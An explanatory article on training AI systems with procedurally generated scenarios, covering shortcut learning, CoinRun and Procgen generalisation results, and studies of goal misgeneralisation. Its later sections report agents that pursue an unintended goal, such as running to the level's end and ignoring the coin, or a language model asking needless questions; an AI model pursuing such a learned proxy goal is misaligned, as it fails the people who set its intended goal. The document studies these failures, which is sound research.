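# Training AI models on procedurally generated scenarios so that they learn general principles

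## How varied cases can teach a rule, and when they cannot

Procedural generation means using an algorithm to produce content that a person would otherwise make by hand. The technique comes from video games. *Rogue* (1980) built new dungeons for every game, and *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into the 64 kilobytes of a home computer by recomputing each star system from a random seed each time the player arrived. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) explains that machine-learning researchers adopted the technique for a different reason. A program that learns to play an old Atari game meets the same levels every time, and it often learns a way of playing that works only on those levels. If an algorithm instead generates many different levels, only what they have in common remains useful to the program.

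Researchers have since applied the idea to simulated robots, reasoning puzzles and the conduct of AI assistants, always hoping that the model will learn the rule the cases share. But a model can instead memorize the individual answers, or learn some other pattern that happens to give the right answers, and its training scores can look the same whichever it does.

### An office assistant

An imaginary assistant, a language model, answers messages for companies and may disclose account data only to the account's owner. Its developers could write a few dozen practice messages by hand, or they could build a generator, which is a program or model that produces training scenarios from a set of variable parts. Their generator has four slots, which it fills with one of 12 businesses (such as a bank, gym or dental practice), one of 10 tones (such as chatty, formal or curt), one of 5 channels (such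 as email or live chat) and one of 2 kinds of sender (owner or not), for a total of 12 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,200 scenarios. Each slot is an axis of variation, a feature that the generator changes between scenarios. A language model then writes each combination as a full message and attaches two records, one with the account owner's name and one with the name of the person who has logged in. The assistant has to compare the two names to follow the rule.

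Now suppose that the language model writing the messages has a habit. Whenever the slot reads "not the owner", it produces the sort of impostor familiar from fraud warnings, who needs the balance within the hour, and it never produces an owner in a hurry. Nobody asked for this, and none of the four slots controls it. Yet in all 1,200 scenarios "refuse urgent requests" now gives exactly the same answers as "refuse non-owners", without any comparing of names. It is a shortcut: a cue that gives the right answer on the training scenarios but is not the intended rule. Producing another 10,000 messages in the same way would not help, because every one of them would repeat the coincidence. (Game-playing agents have fallen for the same thing, in levels where the coin they were supposed to collect always lay in the same place.)

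Adding an axis that varies urgency independently of ownership does help. Risi and Togelius describe a case of this from image recognition. Networks trained on ordinary photographs relied mainly on texture, which was easy to fix once somebody suspected it. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same kind of network on altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Texture no longer identified the object, and the network came to rely more on shape.

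### Rewards and verifiers

Developers usually start with a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. These examples can be good replies for the model to imitate.

Training can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it towards what scored well. The model gets no explanation of the score. In one common version, the model writes several replies to the same scenario, and training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

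The score can come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer or outcome and supplies the reward. For the office assistant, a verifier could search each reply for the account number and compare the result with the ownership slot. Because the generator filled that slot, the right answer is known for every scenario, and no human needs to grade the replies.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, built a real counterpart of this assistant. Their generator, which used GPT-4, varied the setting (an email or a chat, for example), the domain (healthcare, finance and eight others) and the principle that governs disclosure, such as consent. Each scenario contained a task and a mixture of personal details, some of which the task required and some of which the assistant had to keep back. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to give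 the details neutral labels, so that a label could not serve as a shortcut. Their verifier searched the reply for keywords and computed

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{required items present}}{\text{all required items}} - \frac{\text{restricted items present}}{\text{all restricted items}}$$

with a flat −1 for a reply in the wrong format. An assistant that discloses everything earns 1 − 1 = 0, and one that discloses nothing also earns 0, so neither blanket policy pays. Keyword matching does have an obvious hole, since a reply that paraphrased a diagnosis without using the keyword would lose no points.

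### Three held-out tests

To find out what a model has learned, researchers keep some scenarios out of training and use them only for measurement. The usual summary is the generalisation gap. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training scenarios}) - R(\pi, \text{held-out scenarios})$$

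where π is the model's way of acting and R its average score. Suppose the developers train the office assistant on 900 of the 1,200 scenarios and hold out 300. An assistant that has stored 900 answers and guesses at everything else scores 100% and then about 50%, a gap of 50 points. The number needs care, though. An assistant that flips a coin every time has a gap of zero, which is why Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at the held-out score first and treating the gap as a supplement. The assistant that refuses urgent requests has a gap of zero as well, with perfect scores on both sides, because the 300 held-out messages came from the same writer with the same habit.

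So a small gap means little until one knows where the held-out scenarios came from. There are three main possibilities.

The easiest test uses new scenarios from the same generator, but it detects little besides memorisation. Kirk and colleagues complain that many game benchmarks allow only this test, because the generator takes a random seed and returns a level, with no way to request a particular feature. They would prefer generators that let the experimenter control some of the ways levels vary. Experimenters can then at least hold out combinations, for example by training on emails and on gyms but never on an email to a gym.

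A harder test uses values outside the generator's ranges, such as a thirteenth kind of business. In the survey's example, a simulation has friction between 0.5 and 1 during training and 0.2 in the test. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to cope with entirely unseen values unless the model has prior knowledge from elsewhere. A language model has some, because its training text covers far more than 12 kinds of business, so this test is probably easier for the office assistant than for an agent that starts with no prior knowledge.

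The hardest test uses kinds of cases that the generator cannot produce. For the office assistant, these include a relaxed impostor and an owner about to miss a train. A model that succeeds on any scenario from the generator but fails on other cases has overfitted to the generator.

Here is how three imaginary assistants would score. The figures follow from the definitions, assuming the writer's habit carries over to the thirteenth business.

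| What the assistant does | Training scenarios | New scenarios, same generator | Thirteenth business | Calm non-owners and hurried owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls stored answers, otherwise guesses | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuses urgent requests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses non-owners | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a thirteenth business does not expose the shortcut, because the kind of business has nothing to do with urgency. Only the last column separates the shortcut from the rule, and to fill it somebody has to think of calm impostors, which the developers failed to do when they built the generator. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, makes the same point about medicine. When a hospital replaces an imaging device, a model's accuracy can drop, and the standard test on held-out data gives no warning unless the developer foresaw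 the change and included it in the test set.

One partial remedy is to use a test that other people wrote. Lan and colleagues used one alongside their own. On 73 held-out scenarios from their own generator, an open model with 7 billion parameters disclosed everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of cases, up from 29.7% before training. With so few scenarios, a single reply changes the figure by more than a point. On PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark that measures leaks in an assistant's actions and tool calls, the leakage rate fell by up to 40%. The PrivacyLens result is more informative because a pattern that GPT-4 introduced into both the training and test scenarios could have inflated the first figure but would have much less effect on the second.

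### Counting bits

Why would more cases push a model towards the rule at all? The common intuition comes from information theory. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats learning as compression: the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number it takes to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. A sequence that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits shrinks to a one-line program. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly does not shrink at all, and the cheapest description is the list itself.

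We can apply this to the office assistant by comparing how much storage each approach needs. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each memorised case takes 4 bits, the ownership rule takes 1,000 bits and the urgency shortcut takes 400 bits. Memorising n cases takes 4n bits, so it needs less storage than the rule when there are fewer than 250 cases. Beyond 250, memorising needs more, and each new scenario adds to the list while the rule stays the same size.

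The shortcut is a tougher competitor than the list. Say that it fails in 1% of scenarios, because the writer now and then produces a calm impostor. A model can keep the shortcut and store the exceptions, at a total cost of

$$400 + 4 \times 0.01n = 400 + 0.04n$$

This total passes 1,000 only when n is above 15,000. From about 100 cases up to 15,000, the solution that takes the fewest bits is the shortcut plus a short list of stored exceptions. If the shortcut never fails, the total stays at 400 bits, and no number of scenarios will raise it above 1,000.

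Whether the rule is more compact than the shortcut depends on the number of exceptions, not on how common they are. The rule takes 600 more bits to describe than the shortcut, as many as are needed to store 150 exceptions, whether those are spread over 15,000 scenarios or packed into 1,200. At a 1% failure rate, the 1,200 scenarios contain only 12 exceptions, so the developers could get much further by deliberately writing calm impostors than by running the generator for longer. A small training set may also contain no exceptions by chance. If the shortcut fails in 1% of scenarios and training uses 300 drawn at random, the chance that none of the 300 shows a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shortcut would then fit the training set perfectly, even though the generator can produce scenarios where it fails.

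None of these thresholds should be taken literally. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. The number of bits needed to describe an exception is just as debatable. Identifying one scenario among 1,200 takes about 10 bits, and at 10 bits per exception the threshold of 15,000 drops to 6,000.

### What training actually finds

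The bigger limitation is that the storage argument is a heuristic about which solution is simplest. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, with no step that compares the storage totals and selects the lowest, and the argument alone is not enough to predict where those changes lead.

There is some evidence that such demands on a network matter. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that first memorise their training examples and, much later, start to answer unseen examples correctly. The demand in their account is the size of the parameters that a solution needs, and training penalised large parameters. Memorising should require larger parameters with each added example while the general solution should not, which implies a critical size for the training set. To test this, they took networks that already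 generalised and trained them further on far fewer examples than the critical size. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on unseen examples collapsed. That is hard to explain if all that matters is whether the network finds the rule, since these networks had found it. Learning speed also matters, because the late switch occurs only if the network learns the general solution more slowly than the memorised one. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that relative learning speed explained the switch better than storage capacity did in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. However, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report a second threshold that does come from a limit on what the network can represent.

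Real networks also combine a shortcut with memorised exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Blond men were rare in the collection, so gender worked as a shortcut. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test photographs in the group where it did worst. Large networks made no errors on the training photographs but misclassified more than 60% of test photographs in their worst group, blond men. They had enough capacity to memorise the blond men in the training set, so they could fit it without learning a cue that worked for blond men in general. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect performance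 on the exceptions but barely affect it on typical cases.

Sagawa and colleagues then discarded photographs from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than the best network trained on the full dataset. We would expect this from the storage argument, since the exceptions in a balanced set are no longer few enough to take little storage.

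The argument leaves out how easily a given model can detect a given cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes work by Hermann and Lampinen, who gave image models two features that predicted the answer equally well. The models typically favoured whichever feature was easier to read from the untrained network. The closest evidence for language models comes from *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, by Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone if a target feature was present and in a negative tone if it was absent. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. They measured in bits how hard each feature was for the model to detect. When the two features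 always occurred together in training, the model tended to use the easier one.

The researchers then added counterexamples in which the shortcut cue appeared without the target. The model needed none for the easiest targets. In three harder tasks, it stopped following the cue only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training set, respectively. The researchers tested one small model on one shortcut at a time and discarded runs in which training had failed, so the percentages will not carry over to larger systems, though the ordering of the tasks is more likely to.

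Their counterexamples were also all of one type, like the hurried owners in the office example. In most of the harder tasks, training on them did not teach the model to respond correctly when the target appeared without the cue, as with the calm impostor. An assistant could similarly learn that hurried owners are entitled to their data and still hand the same data to a calm impostor, unless the generator produces both kinds of case.

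## CoinRun and Procgen: how many game levels an agent needs

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI built a simple video game called CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it can play levels it has never seen. The agent was a neural network that started with no prior knowledge and chose each move from the picture on the screen. The most common benchmarks at the time set aside no separate levels for testing.

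### How CoinRun works

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes CoinRun, a game in which the goal is to collect a single coin. The character starts at the far left of the level and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are moving and stationary obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. In later work, some agents ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

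The generator builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. There are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. A still image does not show speed, so the researchers painted two small squares in the corner to indicate it.

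They trained nine agents. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps regardless of how many levels it had, which means that an agent with 100 levels played each of them roughly 20,000 times. The researchers then tested every agent on new levels from the same generator. They repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and ran it both with a basic three-layer network and with a deeper one. These are the percentages of levels solved:

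| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

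The basic network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a small gap between its training and test scores remained even at 16,000. Its training score also fell as the number of levels grew. This roughly fits the storage argument, since a network that can no longer memorise every level should score lower in training, but the fall could also be because each level got fewer plays.

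The deeper network needed far fewer levels. When trained on 4,000 levels, it had a gap of about 2 points, compared with 12 for the basic network. With 2,000 levels, it solved slightly more new levels than the basic network did with unlimited levels. With only 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly.

A score of 67% is poor because CoinRun is easy to win by accident. When the same group later released a harder version of the game, they trained an agent with the screen masked out to measure what score it could get without seeing the game. The result corresponds to reaching the coin in about half of the levels.

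### Sixteen more games

One game could be unusual, so the group built a suite of 16, called Procgen, including a new version of CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, a thief must find coloured keys and open locks in the right order to reach a gem. In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds under falling boulders. Depending on the game, the generator varies the layout, the backgrounds, the positions of objects and the times at which enemies appear.

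Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, all the games required 500 to 1,000 levels before agents could generalise to new ones at all. (Small transformers trained on generated regression problems show a threshold in the number of tasks too.)

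An agent can need far more than 10,000 levels. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues tested a maze game in which the agent saw only the 9 by 9 cells around it and had to remember where it had been. After training on 8,000 mazes, it solved 98% of those and 83% of new ones. The gap between training and new mazes disappeared only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap with 8,000 levels.

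### Why training scores rise with more levels

In many Procgen games, agents scored higher on the training levels once the training set passed a certain size. This is odd, because the agents had more levels to master in the same training time, and in ordinary supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score.

The clearest figures come from a harder CoinRun variant with several coins scattered across platforms. With 100 training levels, the agent averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600, the training score dropped to 10.4 while the test score rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, which the agent could not memorise, both scores reached about 16, higher than the 100-level agent scored on its own training levels.

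Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels differ in difficulty. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it almost never reaches the goal of a hard level, and when it fails it gets no reward to learn from. It sometimes succeeds on easy levels, and what it learns there can help it get far enough in harder ones to earn some reward. A random set of 100 levels also contains easy ones, so their presence alone doesn't explain the rise. The researchers state that the agent also has to generalise from one training level to another. If it solves the easy levels by memorising them, that doesn't help it with the hard ones.

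To support the claim that a lack of reward can stop learning, the researchers picked one very hard level in each of eight games and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average reward was still zero in all eight. This supports that part of the explanation, but it does not show that the easy levels cause the rise. Showing that would require an experiment that removes the easy levels from a large training set.

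An earlier study, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), varied difficulty directly, using generators with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. In one game, Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers. Agents trained only on its hardest levels never learned to win. Other agents started at difficulty 0, and the setting rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. These agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels.

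The method did not work in Boulderdash, a game much like Miner. The agents stopped winning at a difficulty of about 0.2, so they never practised on harder levels and scored lower on them than agents that had trained on hard levels throughout.

### Levels in a fixed order

Cobbe and colleagues removed the random choice of levels from Procgen to imitate the fixed levels of old Atari games. Every episode began on the same level, and each time the agent completed a level, it moved to the next one in a set order until it failed.

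In most games the agents learned to complete the first several levels, and their rising training scores looked like ordinary progress. The researchers then put the levels in random order, saw the scores collapse, and concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The agents rarely got past the 20th level, so the experiment also tests training on very few levels, and it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the fixed order. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the training curve, which rose with no sign that the skill would vanish when the order changed.

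### How the number depends on the learner

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the agent, as the two CoinRun networks already showed. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of the network, which multiplies its parameters by about 4 and 16. The larger networks learned faster and also did better on new levels after training on 500. The basic network from the CoinRun experiment almost completely failed to learn.

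Changes to the training procedure also helped. In CoinRun, again with 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues tried several kinds of regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely:

- penalising large parameters;
- switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout);
- rescaling the signals between layers (batch normalisation);
- covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours.

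All of them improved the score on new levels, though dropout helped less than the penalty on large parameters. Combining three of them helped only slightly more than using the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Adding randomness helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones or rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied. Presumably an agent gets little use from a memorised sequence of moves when some of its moves are random. However, these runs lasted twice as long as most of the others, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

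A 2020 competition showed how much a better learning method could improve scores on new levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that contestants had 200 levels per game and only 8 million steps of training. There were 20 games, four of which contestants never saw in advance. On a scale where 0 is roughly what an agent can score without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum, the organisers' baseline reached 0.20 on new levels and the winner reached 0.61. Even with unlimited training levels, the baseline reached only 0.37, though so short a run gave it little time to benefit from the extra levels.

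The runner-up scored 0.53 with the same basic algorithm as the baseline, plus carefully tuned settings and a penalty on large parameters. That team found no benefit from dropout, batch normalisation or altered images, three of the techniques that had helped in CoinRun.

### Procgen since 2025

Researchers still use Procgen, usually with 200 training levels, and agents still score lower on new levels than on the ones they trained on. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports training scores of about 0.9 in most of its set-ups, on the same scale as the competition's, but a best score of 0.674 on new levels.

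Part of the remaining gap between training and new levels came from blurry pictures. At the usual 64 by 64 pixels, it can be hard to see which way a fish or a spaceship is facing. The researchers drew the same games at up to 112 by 112 pixels, without adding any levels. The standard network gained little, because its final layers store every feature separately for every position, and their size grows with the square of the resolution. A variant that averages each feature over the whole image improved steadily as resolution increased. In its widest version, the gap shrank from about 0.3 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects and modest in CoinRun.

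How well an agent generalizes also depends on the examples it imitates. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy people playing 200 levels each of Maze and Heist. Some networks copied players who saw the whole screen, and others copied players who saw only their immediate surroundings, but all the networks received the full screen as input. A player who sees the whole maze can take a direct route that works only in that maze, while a player with a restricted view has to search, which works in any maze. The networks that copied the restricted players did significantly better on new levels.

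The researchers also proved an upper bound on the copying network's shortfall. The part of it that concerns transfer to new levels grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where I is the amount of information the demonstrator uses about the particular level, and m is the number of levels demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term exactly as much as doubling the number of levels. The bound has other terms that more levels do not reduce, including one for how far the restricted player falls short of ideal play, so hiding too much from the player would eventually backfire.

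Keshari (2026), an independent researcher, questions in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* whether the gap means much without a comparison to random play. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games. The gaps in Miner and Heist were nearly identical, at 1.55 and 1.54 points. But the Miner agent scored 5.9 on new levels, compared with 1.2 for random moves, while the Heist agent solved 29% of new levels, compared with 32% for random moves. The Miner agent had learned something that transferred to new levels, but the Heist agent apparently had not. A longer run with somewhat different settings raised Heist's training score from 4.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but its score on new levels stayed at chance.

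Keshari also found that the score depends on how the trained agent picks its moves. An agent assigns a probability to each move, and testers can either draw a move at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. When the Miner agent always took the most probable move, its score fell from 5.9 to 0.6, below random play, possibly because an agent without randomness can get stuck repeating a move that fails. Keshari's runs were few and mostly short, and in five of the eight games the agents clearly beat chance. The Heist result is probably not a fluke, though, since Zisselman and colleagues also note that for years agents in Maze and Heist did little better than a random walk.

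The original question about numbers has come back with a more famous game. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on 100 to 50,000 generated Super Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 others from the same generator. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for finishing. Some earned nothing else, some got a bonus for killing enemies, and some got one for collecting coins and power-ups. These are the percentages of new levels they won:

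| Training levels | No bonus | Bonus for kills | Bonus for collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

A level counts as won if the agent finished it in at least one of ten attempts, so the win rates for a single attempt would be lower. Changing only the bonus changed the point at which adding more levels stopped helping. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the agents with the kill bonus got worse at 50,000 levels because total training time was the same for every set, so they played each level fewer times. They also note that they varied the number of levels but did not measure how much the levels differed from one another.

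The variety of tasks also mattered in *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of 179 generated visual tasks for models that handle both images and text. The paper reports that training on a broad mix of tasks transferred better, and that narrow training could make a model worse at other tasks.

### Levels designed by people

Every test of Procgen, CoinRun and Mario agents described so far used new levels from the same generator as the training levels. Justesen and colleagues also tested their agents on human-designed levels, five for each of four games. They had studied those levels before writing their generators, so transfer was more likely to succeed than it usually would be. The table shows the average score as a share of the maximum possible, calculated from their results for whichever training method did better on hard generated levels.

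| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The skill carried over completely in Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, but not at all in Frogs. The Solarfox result comes from a single training run.

To find out why, the researchers generated 1,000 hard levels per game and mapped them alongside the human-designed ones, placing levels with similar layouts close together. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels lay far from the generated ones. The human designers had left a fixed amount of open space, while the generator produced irregular caves. In Frogs, one human-designed level had a river on the row where the player starts, and the generator never put a river there. But the other four Frogs levels lay near a cluster of generated ones, and the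 agents lost those too, which Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain. A layout map can show that a generator has left something out, but an agent won't necessarily play well on a level that lies close to generated ones.

The comparison was more direct in Zelda, where the researchers also trained agents on four human-designed levels and tested them on a fifth. These agents averaged 1.9 points out of 8 on that level. Agents trained for the same time on generated levels, with a new level in every episode, averaged at most 1.0, even though the generator could produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, depending on the difficulty. On hard generated levels, the best of the agents trained on generated levels scored 4.3, compared with 2.4 for those trained on the four human-designed levels. Four human-designed levels thus prepared agents better for the fifth than an almost unlimited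 number of generated levels that were built differently, though a single test level is weak evidence.

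## CoinRun with a fixed coin: agents that learned the wrong goal

In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to get the coin or to get to the end. Testing the agent on new levels from the same generator cannot show which goal it learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end. This was many times the number of levels that agents in ordinary CoinRun had needed to do about as well on new levels as on training levels. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

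An agent running through a level sometimes touches the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests that it attracted them a little. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, saw no such attraction when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, even though its training levels came from a pool of almost 100 million.

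### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays skilful outside its training scenarios but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The reward contained no mistake, since CoinRun rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but the agent still ended up running for the wall.

Shah and colleagues show the difference between lacking skill and pursuing the wrong goal in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a partner that demonstrated the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and collected repeated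 penalties. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Write τ for the path that an agent takes. One can ask how probable that path would be for something that pursues a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have, and how probable it would be for a "device" that follows fixed rules with no goal in view. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

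$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

The researchers tried this on hand-built paths in a 20 by 20 grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the correct position. A path that wandered until it hit a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to watch the agent and propose a goal that fitted its behaviour.

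Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which roughly means that it would do well after a little more training. Otherwise, they would count the failure as a lack of skill.

Even in a game as simple as CoinRun, it can be hard to identify the wrong goal an agent has learned. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic predicted much higher reward near the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept running. Apparently the critic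 had learned "get to the wall", while the actor had learned "go right".

### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They tried no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also work. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, and an agent that kept the shortcut would have to memorise that many exceptions, which is a lot.

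Shah and colleagues moved the coin much less, placing it at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. A developer who knows that the coin's position is the problem can easily make either change.

Moving the goal a short distance during training did not work as well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues changed Procgen's Maze so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually widened the region. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was no longer a reliable guide to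 the cheese.

### Colours, keys and fixed episode lengths

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the target's colour but not its shape, 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). Whether this is a mistake is debatable, because both "yellow" and "line" described the goal throughout training. A developer who meant the shape would have had to include lines of other colours.

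An agent can also learn a shortcut that only partly matches the goal. In Keys and Chests, a variant of Procgen's Heist, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited the reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

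Training can also hold fixed something less visible than a coin's position, such as the length of an episode. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

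Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, showed a similar failure without any further training. Its prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression, always with exactly two unknowns. Gopher could handle one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned from the examples that it must ask at least one question before answering.

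Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding such features in advance, because too many stay the same throughout training for anyone to list them all.

### Using test levels without rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the agent's goal without rewarding it for moved coins. They used an algorithm from the company Aligned AI that performs what they call concept extrapolation, extending a concept learned in training to new situations.

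The agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, going mainly right and receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get to the right" and "get the coin".

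There were two ways to continue. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidates. Alternatively, a person looked at one typical picture for each candidate and picked the correct one, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that reward. These are the shares of 50,000 other levels with moved coins in which each agent got the coin:

| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Fixed routine of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
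| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, one human choice | 71.70% |

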